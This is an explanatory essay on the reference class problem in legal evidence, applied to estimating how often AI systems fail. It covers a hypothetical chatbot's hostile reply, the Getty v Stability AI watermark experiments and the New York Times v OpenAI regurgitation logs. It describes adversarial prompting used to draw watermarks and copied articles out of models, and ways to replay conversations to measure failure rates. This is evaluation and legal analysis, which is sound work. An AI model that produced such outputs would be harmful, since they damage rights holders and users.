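In the 2001 article *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class?*, Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson raised the philosophers' objection that Shonubi belonged to many classes with different averages, and that an exact-looking figure from one of them hides the uncertainty about whether it was the right class to use. Shonubi was a Nigerian courier at Kennedy Airport, but he also worked as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors as a group presumably carry almost no heroin.

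Toll collectors are easy to dismiss as a comparison group because the courts had already accepted that the seven trips were for smuggling. Couriers on their first few trips and couriers whom customs never caught are more serious alternatives to the 117, but nobody had figures for either group.

The evidence scholar Peter Tillers replied in 2005 that the law can't protect people from being judged as members of classes, because every inference about a person relies on some generalisation about others. The same is true of the "specific" evidence that the appeals court wanted. If officers had found a notebook in which Shonubi recorded his loads, a judge who believed it would have been relying on a generalisation about how accurately smugglers keep such records.

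Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American law professors, agreed that generalisations are unavoidable. But in 2007 they argued that mathematical models can't measure how much a piece of evidence proves, because the answer changes with the class and the evidence doesn't determine which class to use. The parties have to argue about which comparison is better, and someone has to judge. *Generalizations and Reference Classes* (Pardo and Allen, 2021) extended the argument to algorithmic tools in legal decisions.

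*The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), a reply from the same year as their first article, concedes that reference class problems are everywhere. But it denies that people who use probability to analyse evidence ever supposed that each item has one correct class that anyone could find without judgement. A witness can choose a class, defend the choice and then calculate. This seems right, but the calculation can't settle a dispute that is entirely about which class to choose, such as the one between the chatbot company and the journalist.

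Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, defends the appeals court's requirement on moral grounds. He starts from the original version of the rodeo puzzle, by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in which 499 of 1,000 spectators paid and the organisers issued no tickets. The chance that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%. If a civil court requires only a probability above 50%, the organisers can win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid. Kotsoglou thinks that probability theory cannot decide whether a court may judge individuals by group statistics like this, and that the decision depends on how much a legal system values the dignity and autonomy of the individual.

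On that view the requirement exists for the sake of people, so a chatbot has no obvious claim to it, though the man might. If the company argued that he probably provoked the hostile reply because most users who receive one do, it would be making the same kind of inference that the court refused to make about Shonubi. The transcript would be far better evidence of what he wrote.

### Other accidents in product cases

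US courts routinely make a similar choice in product lawsuits, where an injured person often wants the jury to hear about other accidents with the same product. If the aim is to prove a defect, the judge will generally admit evidence of these accidents only if the party offering it shows that they happened in substantially similar circumstances. The product, or at least the relevant part of its design, must usually match, as must the alleged defect and the conditions in which the product failed. Some courts also exclude accidents that happened too long before the one in the lawsuit.

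*Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca*, which a federal appeals court in Denver decided in 1992, arose from a helicopter crash. The plaintiffs blamed a screw that had worked loose inside the engine, and the trial judge let the jury hear about other engines in which such screws had come loose. The manufacturer objected that those incidents were too different from the crash. The appeals court upheld the judge's decision and said that how similar the incidents must be depends on what the evidence is for. A high degree of similarity is required when the plaintiffs use other incidents to prove that the product is dangerous, because that is the question the jury has to answer. Less is required when the incidents only show that the manufacturer had notice of a possible defect. Once the judge admits the incidents, the jury can consider the remaining differences when deciding how much the incidents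 prove.

The standards differ because the jury draws a different inference in each case. To find a defect, it has to infer that whatever made the other engines fail also made this one fail, and that inference is unsound if the others had been running on dirty fuel. For notice, the earlier incident only has to be one that would have led a careful manufacturer to look into the problem. Timing, however, is a stricter limit on evidence of notice. An accident after the crash could not have warned anybody before it, but it can still help to show that the screws were badly designed.

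A lawyer for the man who lost his job could use this distinction. To show a defect, the lawyer would look for other long conversations in which the same version of the chatbot was patient with a distressed user and then became hostile. An earlier complaint about insults during a long conversation about exams might be too different to show a defect, but it could still show that the company had been warned. A complaint about a wrong train time would not help with either. So the right comparison group can change from one question to the next within a single lawsuit. Courts have also begun to face the reference class problem with prompts, as the English High Court did in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

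The test has a large gap because it doesn't produce a rate. It can establish that ten earlier incidents were similar, but ten failures among 200 engines would mean something very different from ten among 200,000. Someone still has to choose engines, flights or hours in the air as the denominator and supply the figure.

### Cheng's proposal to score the classes

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, wanted a more rigorous method of choosing the comparison group than a judge's sense of what is similar. His main example is a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill at least doubled her risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that her risk after the spill was 3%. If she is compared with women under fifty with no family history of cancer, whose risk is 1%, the spill tripled her risk. If the defendant compares her with smokers,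 whose risk is 2%, the spill raised her risk by only half and she loses. Jurors could recognize a class like women who own blue handbags and like sushi as arbitrary, so lawyers offer plausible classes that favor their side.

Cheng's idea was to treat each class as a statistical model. A class that is too broad leaves out information that would improve the prediction. A class that is too narrow picks up accidents of the particular data, which statisticians call overfitting, and predicts new cases badly. Statisticians already have formulas for balancing these two errors, and Cheng proposed that courts use them to compare the classes that the parties put forward. The best known is the Akaike information criterion:

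AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the likelihood, the probability the fitted model gives to the observed data. A lower score is better. A closer fit raises L and lowers the score, while each extra quantity adds 2 to the score. A split that adds one more rate is therefore worth making only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

Suppose that a company grades 2,000 conversations for breaches of its policy on tone, which are much more common than hostile replies, and finds the following:

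| | Short conversations | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | 4 of 500 | 16 of 500 |
| Recipes | 1 of 500 | 1 of 500 |

One model uses a single rate for everything. Another has one rate for each topic, and a third has one for each combination of topic and length. For a group with n conversations, h breaches and an estimated rate of r = h/n, the contribution to ln L is h · ln r + (n − h) · ln(1 − r). Adding up the groups gives these scores:

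| Model | k | ln L | AIC | Rate for a long conversation about a lost job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | 1 | −121.1 | 244.2 | 1.1% |
| By topic | 2 | −112.5 | 228.9 | 2.0% |
| By topic and length | 4 | −108.5 | 225.1 | 3.2% |

The third model has the best score, so the man's conversation belongs with long conversations about losing a job. If 8 of the 20 job-loss breaches had occurred in short conversations and 12 in long ones, the third model would have scored 232.1 and the topic model would have had the best score. The long conversations would still have had a higher breach rate, but the difference would have been too small to justify two more estimates.

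So far the method does what Cheng hoped, but it works much less well for the rare harms that people usually ask about. Suppose the company grades the same 2,000 conversations for hostile replies and finds none. Every model then predicts the data perfectly with its rates set to zero, so ln L is 0 and AIC is 2k. The scores are 2, 4 and 8, and the broadest class is chosen because its score is lowest, even if all the danger is in long conversations about losing a job. A company that preferred the product-wide rate could get this result by collecting too little data.

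A single hostile reply causes a different problem. If one of the 2,000 conversations contains a hostile reply, the model with a single rate scores 19.2. Suppose that ten of the conversations, including that one, mention a dentist. A model that gives those ten their own rate scores 10.5, which is much better. The penalty counts the rates in the model but not the splits that someone tried before finding it, and any incident has many rare features that could define a split. AIC also rests on a large-sample approximation, which is poor when a group contains one event or none. Rejecting the dentist split therefore requires the intuition about sensible classes that the formula was supposed to replace.

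Cheng admitted that no one knows how to find the single best model. He thought courts don't need to, because a jury only has to decide whose proposed class is better. That is reasonable if one of the two classes is good, but both may be poor. AIC scores are also comparable only when both models predict the same data. The journalist's 400 replays and the company's logs are different data, so a court can't use AIC to choose between the 3% and the 1 in 2 million. The journalist could use it to compare two ways of dividing the logs, if allowed to see them.

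### Franklin's reply about relevant features

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, thought that courts could use a simpler method. They would identify the features of a case that are relevant to the outcome, then use the class of cases that share all of them. A feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, as the number of bathrooms is with the price of a house, unless other features already provide the same information. This amends Reichenbach's narrowest-class rule, because irrelevant features no longer narrow the class.

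People can learn which features are relevant by measuring correlations or by drawing on what they already know. Background knowledge ruled out Shonubi's job as a toll collector. Since such knowledge can be wrong, Franklin wanted opponents to be able to challenge it, for example by cross-examining experts. Investigators can also rerun a chatbot conversation with one feature changed, which they couldn't do with Shonubi's trips. When the investigators in the invented example removed the sixty earlier messages, hostile replies fell from 12 in 400 to 0 in 2,000, which is better evidence that the history matters than any correlation in the logs.

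Franklin warned that two features can matter together even though neither matters alone. The graded conversations contain a milder version of this. Length made no difference to the rate of breaches in conversations about recipes, but quadrupled it in conversations about losing a job. Someone who tested length only on recipe conversations would have dropped it as a relevant feature.

When too few cases share all the relevant features, Franklin's method runs into the same trouble as Reichenbach's. An investigator has to use wider classes, and their figures may conflict, as those for the scouts and the Canadians did in the rodeo example. Franklin calls this problem unsolved. When the figures disagree sharply, any way of combining them is unreliable, and a court may have to hear arguments about which feature matters more.

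Very large data sets create the opposite problem. With hundreds of millions of conversations, almost any feature will show some small correlation with the outcome, and the class of conversations that share all of those features may shrink to a single one. Someone has to decide how strong a correlation must be before a feature is used to define the class.

Franklin also doubted that AIC had a good theoretical basis. Choosing models with few parameters works well in physics, where people expect simple laws, but he saw less reason to trust it in economics. Other methods predict just as well by smoothing, which replaces each observed value with a weighted average of values near it. Statisticians decide how much to smooth by cross-validation, which means leaving out one observation at a time and checking how well the others predict it.

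Smoothing would remove one arbitrary choice from the chatbot example, where someone had to decide how many messages make a conversation "long". An investigator could instead give the most weight to conversations with about sixty messages and less to those further from sixty in either direction. These are the weights w(x) in the formula for the class rate, and the investigator can test them with cross-validation. But the investigator still has to decide how to measure how near two conversations are, which is easy for the number of messages but hard for their content.

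### When two forecasts disagree about many conversations

AIC and feature selection both need someone to propose the classes. Roth and Tolbert found a way to get a useful class from a disagreement between two models. They distinguish the traditional problem, which is about one prediction for one individual, from what they call the reference class problem at scale, where two models fit the data equally well on every class anyone has thought to check but make very different predictions for many individuals.

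Suppose that two forecasters study the company's conversations about losing a job. There are 25,000 of these a day, and a tenth are long. The first forecaster gives every conversation a 1 in 5,000 chance of a hostile reply. The second gives the long ones a 1 in 500 chance and the short ones zero. Both therefore predict 50 hostile replies over ten days, and suppose exactly 50 occur. The two forecasts are equally good for the topic as a whole and for the whole product. But they disagree about every conversation, and the disagreement divides the conversations into two groups, long ones where the second forecaster's estimate is higher and short ones where it is lower.

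| Ten days of conversations about losing a job | 25,000 long | 225,000 short |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 5 | 45 |
| Second forecast | 50 | 0 |
| Observed | 48 | 2 |

The first forecast is badly wrong on both groups. The second is close on the long conversations, but it ruled out incidents in short ones, and two occurred. If both forecasters adjust their figures to match the counts, they will agree on about 1 in 520 for long conversations and 1 in 112,500 for short ones, without first having to agree that length was the right feature to use.

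Roth and Tolbert's general argument has the same structure. They choose a tolerance ε, collect all the cases on which the two models differ by more than ε, and split them into two groups according to which model gives the higher figure. If these cases make up at least a share ε of all cases, one of the groups contains at least a share ε/2 of all cases. Within that group the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so the true average can't be within ε/2 of both. Counting outcomes in the group will therefore show that at least one model is wrong. Correcting that model's predictions there reduces its average squared error, and the process can start again with the corrected model. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, which happens only when the models agree on nearly all cases.

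In their example, the models start with a squared error of at most 0.1 and must agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases. Reaching this agreement with 95% confidence takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases, ignoring constant factors. The number of cases needed does not depend on how complicated the models are.

A tolerance of 5 percentage points is useless for hostile replies, because forecasts of zero and 1 in 500 differ by less than that. The bound on the number of cases grows in proportion to 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance to half a percentage point, which is still too coarse, multiplies the bound by about 3,200, to more than 100 million cases. The bound covers the worst case, however. The two forecasters needed only 250,000 conversations, because they knew where they disagreed and one of them was wrong by a factor of ten.

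The developer can use this half of the result because it has millions of logs. If two teams have different risk models, the developer doesn't need to decide which of their reference classes is right. It can count the outcomes in cases where the models disagree and correct whichever model fails. This works only if both teams accept the same data and outcome criterion, and the chatbot doesn't change during the count. The journalist can't take part without access to the logs.

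The other half concerns the investigator with one incident, and its result is negative. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) say that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. (This is the philosopher Scott Weinstein, not the judge.) They imagine a place where it rains on about half of all days. Every day might have a 50% chance of rain, or God might have picked half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. No one could tell from weather records which was true, however long people kept them.

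Logs of chatbot conversations have the same limitation, since the agreed figure of 1 in 520 doesn't show how the risk varies among the long conversations. Replaying the man's conversation would give a figure specific to it, but the investigator would still have to decide which figure to act on.

Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. It doesn't comfort him that the models agree about everyone else. They answer that such people are few, so an institution can give each of them more attention, for example by sending the case to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is better for the person. An investigator who has one transcript and two defensible figures could borrow the second suggestion. If the question is whether to keep the chatbot available to people in the man's position while engineers look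 for the cause, the investigator would use the higher figure, because it gives those people the benefit of the doubt.

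## What happened when courts had to decide whose prompts counted

In November 2025 Joanna Smith, a judge at England's High Court of Justice, had to decide which prompts could show how an AI system behaves in ordinary use. Her judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion, so none of its figures applies to hostile chatbot replies. But much like the chatbot company and the journalist, the two sides disagreed about which inputs to look at and how much weight to give each.

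Getty Images licenses photographs. Pictures on its websites carry a Getty Images or iStock watermark, and only customers who buy a licence get a clean copy. Stable Diffusion's training data included some watermarked pictures, and the model sometimes drew a distorted watermark on a new image. Getty claimed that this infringed its trade marks. Stability AI, the company behind the model, replied that Getty had used contrived prompts to get its examples.

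### What Getty had to prove

Both sides agreed that Getty had to show, for each version of the model and each of the two watermarks, that at least one image bearing that watermark had probably appeared in the United Kingdom. Stability could have pleaded that the infringement was too slight to matter, but it didn't. One image was therefore enough in each case, and Getty didn't have to prove how often the watermarks appeared.

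A requirement of just one watermarked image is easy to meet when people make a great many images. Suppose UK users made a million images with one version, and each image had the same chance R of carrying a watermark. The chance of at least one watermark would be 1 − (1 − R)^1,000,000, which passes 50% once R is above about 1 in 1.4 million. By Getty's count, users of DreamStudio, Stability's own website for making images, had made 170 million images worldwide by October 2022.

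The two sides also agreed that images Getty had made for the lawsuit would help only if their prompts were representative of what real users type. It was not enough to show that a watermark was possible, because a prompt that nobody sends adds nothing to the class rate, R = Σ w(x) · p(x). Getty's experiments could show that p(x), the chance of a watermark on prompt x, was above zero, but the prompt's weight, w(x), is zero if nobody sends it.

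### Prompts chosen to produce watermarks

Getty's expert, Professor Farid, ran the experiments with the company's solicitors. Some prompts were captions copied from Getty's websites, such as a long description of Barack Obama reviewing troops during a French state visit. Others were the same captions reworded by ChatGPT. Ms Varty, who chose the prompts for Getty, made up several in the style of its captions, including one about Fred Smith of the fictional football club Brittingham Hotspur celebrating a win over Arsenal. She also wrote short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art", because she understood that those phrases might produce watermarks.

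These are the watermarked images that Getty relied on from the experiments:

| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | Prompts Varty wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 8 | none | 8 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| SD XL and 1.6 | none | none | none |

The table counts successes but not attempts, so it doesn't give a rate for the earlier versions. Getty made 2,600 attempts on SD XL and version 1.6, the latest models in the case, without producing a watermark. In additional experiments for a part of the claim that Getty later dropped, SD XL produced a watermark on a picture of the actor Donald Glover, and version 1.6 produced three on pictures of the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. One of the Gabba prompts included the words "Getty Images", which put it outside the case.

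Varty testified that she was only trying to get watermarks and would have kept using a prompt that produced them, even if the pictures were ugly or absurd. Stability's expert, Professor Brox, called the experiments an "adversarial attack" but did not mean this as a criticism. He considered them valid as "a proof of existence", since they tested whether anyone could find a prompt that led to a watermark. Farid agreed that the experiments could not measure how likely a watermark was. Measuring that would have required many more images per prompt and an enormous range of users' prompts.

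The experts also agreed that Getty's prompts probably overestimated how common watermarks were. Stable Diffusion was trained on Getty's pictures, so someone who typed a Getty caption was asking for the kind of image that had carried a watermark in the training data. Farid accepted this as a reasonable explanation for the large number of watermarks, but he didn't have the data to estimate the size of the effect, so Getty's results couldn't be corrected for it.

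### Prompts drawn from users

Stability took 1,000 prompts at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 2 million images and the prompts that users of versions 1.1 to 1.4 had typed to make them. It made four images per prompt with each of versions 1.4, 2.1, SD XL and 1.6, or 4,000 images per version. None of the images had a watermark.

If the 4,000 clean images are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.075% on the watermark rate. But the experts agreed that some prompts produce watermarks often and others hardly ever, so images from the same prompt are not independent. Counting the 1,000 prompts instead of the images raises the bound to 0.3%. Suppose that 0.2% of users' prompts always produced a watermark and the rest never did. A random set of 1,000 prompts would miss all of the prompts that produce watermarks about 13% of the time, and making four images from each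 prompt would not change that. With 4,000 different prompts, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 3,000.

Both bounds are far too high to settle whether even one watermark had appeared in the UK. An article cited in the case estimated that people made 2 million images a day through Stability's official channels, so a rate of 0.075% would mean 1,500 watermarks a day.

The result for version 1.4 is a better reason to doubt the test. Stability conceded that watermarks from versions 1.1 to 1.4 were "non-trivial", yet version 1.4 also produced none on the 1,000 prompts. Since the test missed a known problem in version 1.4, it can't show that SD XL and 1.6 were free of it.

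Brox agreed that using these prompts probably led to an underestimate of how common watermarks were. Both experts thought DiffusionDB might contain too many prompts from artists. Someone who wants a painting of a dragon is less likely to ask for the sort of picture Getty sells than someone who wants an illustration for a news story. So Stability had drawn its prompts at random, but from a collection that did not represent the full range of use.

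In a second test, Stability used 525 prompts that matched Getty captions and made about 2,100 images with each of the same four versions. It found no watermarks, apart from two very distorted ones that Farid identified on a single image. Smith thought this showed only that a small sample of captions had not produced watermarks. Varty's captions had produced watermarks on versions 1.4 and 2.1, so even among Getty captions, the result depended on which ones someone tried.

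### Whether users copied captions

Getty argued that it was natural for users to copy a caption, because they might want something close to a Getty picture without paying for it. To support this, it searched 470,000 prompts that customers had typed into its own image generator and found 690, about 0.15%, in which five or more words matched a Getty caption.

Stability compared these with 10,000 prompts that people had sent to SD XL and version 1.6 on three days in March and April 2025. Getty had agreed to the sampling protocol and picked the days.

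| Words matching a Getty caption | Getty's generator, per 10,000 prompts | Stable Diffusion, per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 15 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 8 | 0 |
| 15 or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20 or more | 3 | 0 |

The single match was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write without having seen Getty's website. Getty's figures were probably too low, because the 470,000 prompts were in many languages and the 690 matches were all in English. A Getty witness accepted that the two groups of users behaved differently.

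The sample was large enough for that conclusion. If Stable Diffusion users copied captions as often as Getty's customers did, 10,000 prompts would contain about 15 matches of five or more words, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 1 in 200,000. But the sample can't show that nobody copied captions. For matches of ten or more words, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000 prompts, or 600 a day at 2 million prompts a day. Getty complained at the trial that the sample was too small, but Smith answered that Getty had accepted the protocol and had never proposed a larger sample.

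She rejected the copied captions as unrepresentative because she had no evidence that any real user of Stable Diffusion had pasted one in and got a watermark. She rejected the reworded captions too. Brox had testified that rewording would make no real difference because the concepts in the text were what mattered, and it seemed even less likely that a user would find a caption and then reword it. Angell and colleagues found that rewording had large effects, so his view about images may not carry over to chatbots. She also rejected the prompts that Varty wrote in the style of captions, because they copied Getty's house style, including its unusual way of writing dates.

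### Deciding without a probability

Smith said none of the experiments let her determine the statistical probability of a watermark. She decided the question by asking whether real users had typed prompts like the remaining ones and whether each version had produced watermarks in response.

For "vector art" prompts, the judge had a post from a Reddit user who asked for vector art of a factory in August 2022 and got iStock watermarks. Getty's tests produced the same result with versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. She inferred that at least one person in the UK had probably also got watermarks from each version after asking for vector art.

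The only real example of a "news photo" prompt was for a picture of Donald Trump in jail, made with version 1.5, which was not part of the case. Smith took it as evidence that people type the phrase, then relied on Getty's experiments to show what other versions did with it. In the formula's terms, she took evidence about w(x) from one version and evidence about p(x) from others. This was reasonable because people who want a realistic picture probably use similar phrases whichever version they have. Assuming that the versions themselves behaved alike would have been much less safe, since they had different training data and filters. She refused to treat watermarks from one version as evidence against another.

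Smith treated users in different countries as one class because nobody had suggested the model worked differently in the UK, even though none of the real examples could be shown to come from there. Stability also objected that its documentation told people not to use the model for realistic pictures of real events. Smith thought users would play around with it anyway, so prompts could be representative of real use even if the developer had advised against them.

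Smith narrowed the class for a reason unrelated to prediction. She found that Stability was not legally responsible for copies of the earliest versions that people had downloaded from certain research pages. Stability cited an estimate that its own channels accounted for 690 million of the 12.59 billion images made with Stable Diffusion and its variants, or less than 5.5%. Smith thought that even the UK's part of that 690 million was likely to be a very large number, and found that watermarks had probably appeared.

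She concluded that at least one UK user had probably seen a Getty watermark from each of versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. She could find the same for iStock watermarks only with the first three versions. She found no evidence that anyone in the UK had seen either kind from SD XL or 1.6. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the result as "limited" and "historic" trade mark infringement.

The reports from users and staff that Smith relied on also show how much the watermark rate depended on the reference class. Before the first release, a Stability employee noticed watermarks in perhaps one of every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. In October 2022 a user told Getty about a prompt for which well over half the images had an iStock watermark. Stability's random prompts produced none in 4,000 images with version 1.4. These figures come from different versions and very different ways of counting,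 but they are compatible, as are the five rates for the man's reply.

For the two later versions, Smith relied partly on the lack of online reports. People had complained on Reddit about earlier watermarks, but Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord for later ones and found none. Stability's internal messages also showed that engineers had worked on removing watermarked pictures from the training data before they released SD XL. Getty answered that users throw away a bad image and make another, so few would report it. Smith agreed that they probably do throw it away, but said that Getty still had to prove that such an image existed. The lack of reports is good evidence that watermarks became much less common, but weak evidence that there were none, because complaints would stop well before the watermarks did.

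Better evidence was available. In June 2024 Stability's lawyers said that the company held more than 243 million images made by DreamStudio users, but that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive. Getty dropped its request for them. Smith noted that Getty could have analysed or even sampled the images, and could not complain about the result after choosing not to. If a random sample of 300,000 images had contained no watermarks, the upper bound on the watermark rate would have been 1 in 100,000. Transferring that sample would have taken about 35 minutes if transfer time depends on the number of images. The sample would also have avoided most of the argument over whose prompts were realistic, because real users had written all the prompts.

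In Getty's case, Smith therefore decided a narrower question than people usually ask about a chatbot. To find that R was above zero, she only needed a prompt with some weight and some chance of producing a watermark. Stability called the number of watermarks from version 2.1 insignificant, but it had not pleaded that defence, so she didn't have to rule on it. If it had, she would have needed a rate, and both experts had told her the experiments could not provide a reliable one.

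The man who lost his job would pass Smith's test without any experiment, because he is a real user who typed those sixty messages and got the hostile reply. The journalist's exact replays also use input that somebody really sent, unlike Getty's captions. A lawyer who wrote new paraphrases of the man's last message would still need evidence that people say such things. None of this would show whether the reply was a 3% event or a 1 in 2 million event.

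### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

In a copyright case in New York, news publishers have sought the evidence that Getty did not seek. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached examples of OpenAI's models reproducing its articles, which the industry calls regurgitation. OpenAI replied publicly that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts and that regurgitation was "a rare bug". The Times could use its examples to show that the copying was possible, but it needed records of ordinary use to show how often it happened.

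The Times and the other plaintiffs asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost, and the publishers accepted a sample of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. If OpenAI had chosen the search terms, it would also have chosen the outcome criterion for any rate calculated from the sample, and the publishers couldn't have looked for copies that its search missed.

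Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on 4 September 2026. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives these results, some from its own expert and some from the publishers' experts:

| Test | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million user conversations | Verbatim copies | 24 |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | Outputs with copying | 0 of more than 68,000 |
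| OpenAI's adversarial prompts for 19 works | Share of the text copied | 2.3% on average |
| The publishers' 250 million prompts | Works copied in part | Under 2.6% |
| The same prompts, within those works | Share of the text copied | Under 4.4% on average |

The brief calls regurgitation "extremely rare", which is also how the invented company described its hostile reply. The 24 copies are 0.00012% of the sample, or about 1 in 830,000. Allowing for sampling error, the rate would be between roughly 1 in 1.3 million and 1 in 560,000, so the estimate is fairly precise for whatever population the sample represents. At the sample's rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies.

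Only the first two rows are rates per use, and the second doesn't confirm the first. If ChatGPT copied as often in the test by OpenAI's expert as in ordinary conversations, or 1 time in 830,000, the expected number of copies in 68,000 outputs would be 0.08. The expert would very likely have found none. The last three rows measure how much of a work someone can extract by trying hard, so 2.3% of an article's text can't be compared with 0.00012% of conversations.

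OpenAI also reports lower rates from the publishers' own experts, ranging from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The lowest rate would mean less than half a copy in 20 million conversations, so that expert must have used a larger denominator, perhaps by counting replies instead of conversations or by including an additional set of logs. The experts were also looking for different publishers' articles, and ChatGPT has less to copy from a small archive.

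A narrower class, such as conversations in which someone asked for the text of an article, would help the publishers' case. If, hypothetically, 1 in 10,000 conversations were of this kind, the sample would contain 2,000 of them. If all 24 copies came from those conversations, the rate would be 1.2%. OpenAI says that people don't use ChatGPT to get copies of old articles and that its models are trained to refuse. If so, the overall rate is low partly because people seldom ask for copies.

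How often copying happens matters more here than it did in Getty's case because OpenAI claims fair use, which depends partly on harm to the market for the articles. The longest copies identified in the brief were 29 and 43 words, and rare fragments of that length are unlikely to replace a subscription. But the publishers' main count is of the articles they say OpenAI took, which number 10.8 million according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A low rate of copying in ChatGPT's answers does not rebut a claim about what went into its training.

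The publishers dispute that the 20 million conversations are representative. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI deleted or replaced about a tenth of the sample they had selected, leaving too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. They also say OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which Wang called "unusable", and that a later version still hid some of the publishers' names and web domains. These are one side's allegations, but either problem could distort the rate. Deletions can change which conversations are in the class, and a redaction in the middle of a copied sentence can keep a search from finding the copy.

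The missing tenth alone probably can't make a very rare event common. To raise the overall rate to 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 1,000 of the 2 million missing conversations would have to contain a copy, some 800 times the rate OpenAI's expert found in the sample. That is conceivable if people who ask for paywalled articles are much more likely than others to delete the conversation afterwards. According to the publishers, OpenAI also destroyed billions of consumer conversations, including ones that users had deleted, and nearly all records of use through its developer interface. The rate in that destroyed material can't be calculated from the consumer conversations that survive.

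The reference class also depends on when the conversations took place. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it had installed a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A rate that pools conversations from before and after the filter averages two versions of the product, which Smith declined to do with Stable Diffusion. The older logs are better for estimating what ChatGPT did before the filter, and the newer ones for what it does now.

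Each side has called logs unrepresentative when the other wanted to use them. OpenAI said this of 78 million older conversations while it was resisting their production. The News Plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose, while allowing the publishers to use them to show how ChatGPT handles their articles. The publishers' request is consistent because even a biased sample can prove that copying occurs. OpenAI wants to use the same conversations to show that copying is rare, and missing conversations could skew that estimate.

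## What repeated sampling of language models shows

Someone without access to a company's logs can run its model many times and count the bad replies. Getty's experiments were too small to give a rate, but researchers have run larger tests of chatbots. The rates they report depend heavily on which inputs they used and how they counted bad replies.

### How to measure a failure rate

To measure the replay rate of the man's conversation, a tester would follow four steps:

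1. Restore the full input, including the hidden instructions, the stored memory and all sixty messages. The chatbot's earlier replies have to stay as they were, because if the model writes new ones, each run becomes a different conversation.
2. Fix the model version and the settings. Some model names point to whichever version is newest, so the tester should request the exact version that the man used, at the same temperature.
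3. Run the model a number of times chosen in advance, starting from the saved input each time.
4. Grade every reply against an outcome criterion written before the runs.

Choosing the number of runs in advance matters because a tester who stops at the first hostile reply will, on average, overestimate the rate of hostile replies. If the true rate is 3% and the tester divides one by the number of runs it took, the estimate will average about 11%, since a few early failures produce very high estimates.

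Testers outside the company can seldom restore everything, and each gap changes the class they sample:

| What is missing | What the tester samples instead |
|---|---|
| The original model version | The same input on a different model |
| Hidden instructions | The model with no instructions, or with a guess at them |
| Stored memory | The same messages from a user the chatbot knows nothing about |
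| Identical hosting | The same input under varying server conditions |

Once a company retires a model, outsiders usually can't replay an incident on it. A company can also change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 that cut unsatisfactory responses in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. Suppose the man's incident happened that September, when 3% of replays would have produced a hostile reply, and the update cut that rate by the same proportion. In November, 400 replays would produce about two to four hostile replies instead of 12. That result would help someone decide whether the chatbot is safe now, but it would understate the risk the man faced.

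Hidden instructions can matter just as much. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model played teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot had no hidden instructions. In the rest, hidden instructions gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put the teenager's safety first. Across 22 safety criteria, chatbots failed 43.3% of the time without the instructions and 24.9% with them. The failure rate for encouraging emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the rate for missing indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A tester who lacks a chatbot's real instructions therefore can't correct for their absence by multiplying every failure rate by the same factor.

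Mock and colleagues had to write their own instructions because many companies keep theirs secret. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) instead reports 8,640 simulated conversations run without any hidden instructions, to measure the models' basic behaviour. The resulting rates describe the models but may not match those of any product that people use.

Stored memory is harder to reconstruct because it changes. The man could copy the memories in his account today, but the chatbot may have added or dropped some since the incident. If it had stored a note about an earlier argument with him, a tester with a new account would be sampling its replies to people who never had that argument.

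Differences in hosting are usually the least serious gap, because replies vary at ordinary temperatures anyway. They matter more at temperature 0, where a tester might assume that a single run shows the only reply the model would give.

### How much the answer changes from run to run

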